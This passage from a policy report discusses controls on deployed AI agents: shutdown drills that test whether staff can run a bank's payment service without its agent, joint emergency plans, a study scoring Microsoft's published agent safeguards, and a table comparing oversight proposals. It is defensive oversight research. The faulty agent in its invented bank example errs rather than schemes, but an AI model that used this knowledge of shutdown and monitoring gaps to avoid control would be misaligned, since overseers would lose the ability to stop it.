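Stephen T wants regular shutdown drills and an FSB-published example of a shutdown, from noticing the fault to confirming that every credential no longer works and reviewing what happened. The FSB's draft practices already tell firms to include AI in their tests and exercises. A more demanding drill would also have employees run the service without the agent after the shutdown.

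Suppose the payment agent releases 2,000 payments a day, or about 83 an hour. During a two-hour drill, roughly 167 payments would need a human decision. At 12 minutes each, these would take about 33 hours of work, enough to occupy 17 employees for the whole drill. If the bank has only six people who still know how to investigate disputes, they would decide 60 payments and leave more than 100 customers waiting. The bank could send the result to its supervisor, who would learn more from it than from a written continuity plan.

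North American grid operators have long taken part in GridEx, a large simulation of attacks on the power network held every two years. Such an exercise could include the loss of every agent that runs on one model, which would test many companies at once. Hospitals would have to be more careful, because even a short interruption could harm a patient. They could start with a simulation and then switch off one agent at a time with extra staff present.

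Stix and colleagues propose that AI companies and governments prepare joint emergency plans for threats that get past a company's own controls. They had very advanced AI in mind, but a cloud provider and its regulators could agree on a similar plan for a faulty maintenance agent. If they rehearse the plan, the main danger is that the company makes the drill too easy, for example by announcing it weeks ahead and holding it on a quiet Sunday.

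### Scoring companies in public

Several organisations already grade AI developers on safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an AI Safety Index, and SaferAI rates how developers manage risk. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, August 2026) adapts the idea to companies that deploy agents, whether or not they train models. It defines resilience as society's ability to absorb a failure, recover from it and make the next one less likely.

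The researchers based their 16 indicators mainly on an existing list of recommended safeguards for agents. They tested the indicators on Microsoft, partly because it publishes so much. They searched 21 Microsoft documents for 306 keywords, then read the 142 relevant excerpts and sorted them by indicator.

| Group | Indicators | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | How widely the company deploys agents; how much autonomy they have; whether it presents them as people; limits on their use | Microsoft promotes increasingly autonomous "digital workers"; many sensitive uses trigger an internal process rather than a ban |
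| Coping | Rapid intervention; logs; human review of high-risk decisions; repair of errors | Strong evidence of logs; no commitment to emergency shutdown or compensation |
| Adaptive | Agent identity; incident disclosure; rewards for finding flaws; risk thresholds; tests before use; attack tests by outsiders | Identity and testing well covered; little disclosure of incidents; no evidence of rewards specific to agents |
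| Transformative, a part of adaptive | Defensive tools that help others; controls that customers can set | Both well covered |

Simons and colleagues conclude that Microsoft's documents are strongest on safeguards that it can also sell, and weakest where a commitment might cost it money. They expect other companies with the same incentives to look similar, but accept that they cannot show this from one company. They also stress that the exercise is an illustration and not a score, since Microsoft may have safeguards it has not published and the published ones may not work.

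A fair score would be hard to produce. Fifteen excerpts concerned the repair of errors, one of the highest counts for any indicator, but most used "remediation" to mean fixing security problems, not helping people an agent had harmed. A score based on the number of excerpts would have given Microsoft credit for them anyway. Simons and colleagues also write that the documents do not discuss rapid intervention, although their evidence includes software that detects and stops an agent's risky actions. They have not yet tested whether two people would sort the excerpts the same way.

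Most of the evidence is about agents that Microsoft sells, not those it uses internally. One exception is its internal security system, in which agents investigate 75% of incoming incidents by themselves. To score a bank's internal agents, researchers would need facts that banks rarely publish, such as how many agents can move money and how long employees take to approve a payment. If they had only the bank's annual report, they might give the bank a good score because the report used the phrase "with human oversight".

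A law could require banks to publish a few such totals and have an auditor check them. Publishing weaknesses before they are fixed could help attackers, so a bank could report a failed shutdown test to its supervisor at once and to the public after fixing the problem. Simons and colleagues suggest checking whether companies that score well on particular indicators have fewer or milder incidents. Until someone checks this, a high score mainly shows that a company publishes good documents.

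### The proposals compared

The table applies each proposal to the invented bank, whose agent has wrongly released a payment to a fraudster. It assumes that the bank and its supervisor have made the changes described above.

| Proposal | Who receives the information | How soon | What it could have shown | Main cost | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential register | Supervisor | Before launch and after each change | The agent could release $500 by itself | Keeping entries up to date | A team does not register its agent |
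| Regular summaries | Supervisor | Weekly or quarterly | Reversed payments were rising | Staff time | Totals omit errors that nobody noticed |
| Identifiers and logs | Other banks see the identifier; supervisors can open the log | Seconds for the identifier, days for the log | Which agent released the payment and what it had read | Secure storage | The log is incomplete, or a thief steals it |
| Shared incident database | Other banks and supervisors | Hours to weeks | Other banks had the same fault after a model update | Preparing comparable reports | Firms do not admit mistakes |
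| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, then the bank and the public | Weeks to months | The monitoring software had a gap | Expert staff and access to confidential data | The bank narrows or ends their access |
| Resident inspectors | Supervisor | The same day | Reviewers had too little time | A permanent team of experts | Inspectors grow too close to the bank |
| Protected staff reports | Supervisor | When an employee speaks up | Managers had ignored warnings about the reviews | Investigating complaints | Employees are afraid, or see nothing |
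| Approval gates | The bank's managers, and the supervisor if it requires notice | Before the agent gains authority | The agent had not passed its tests | Delayed automation | The gate becomes a formality |
| Drills without agents | The bank and its supervisor | Once or twice a year | Too few employees could take over after a shutdown | Staff time and slower service | The bank makes the drill too easy |
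| Public scoring | Everyone | About once a year | The bank had made no promise to compensate victims | Research, and audits of the figures | Good documents earn a good score |
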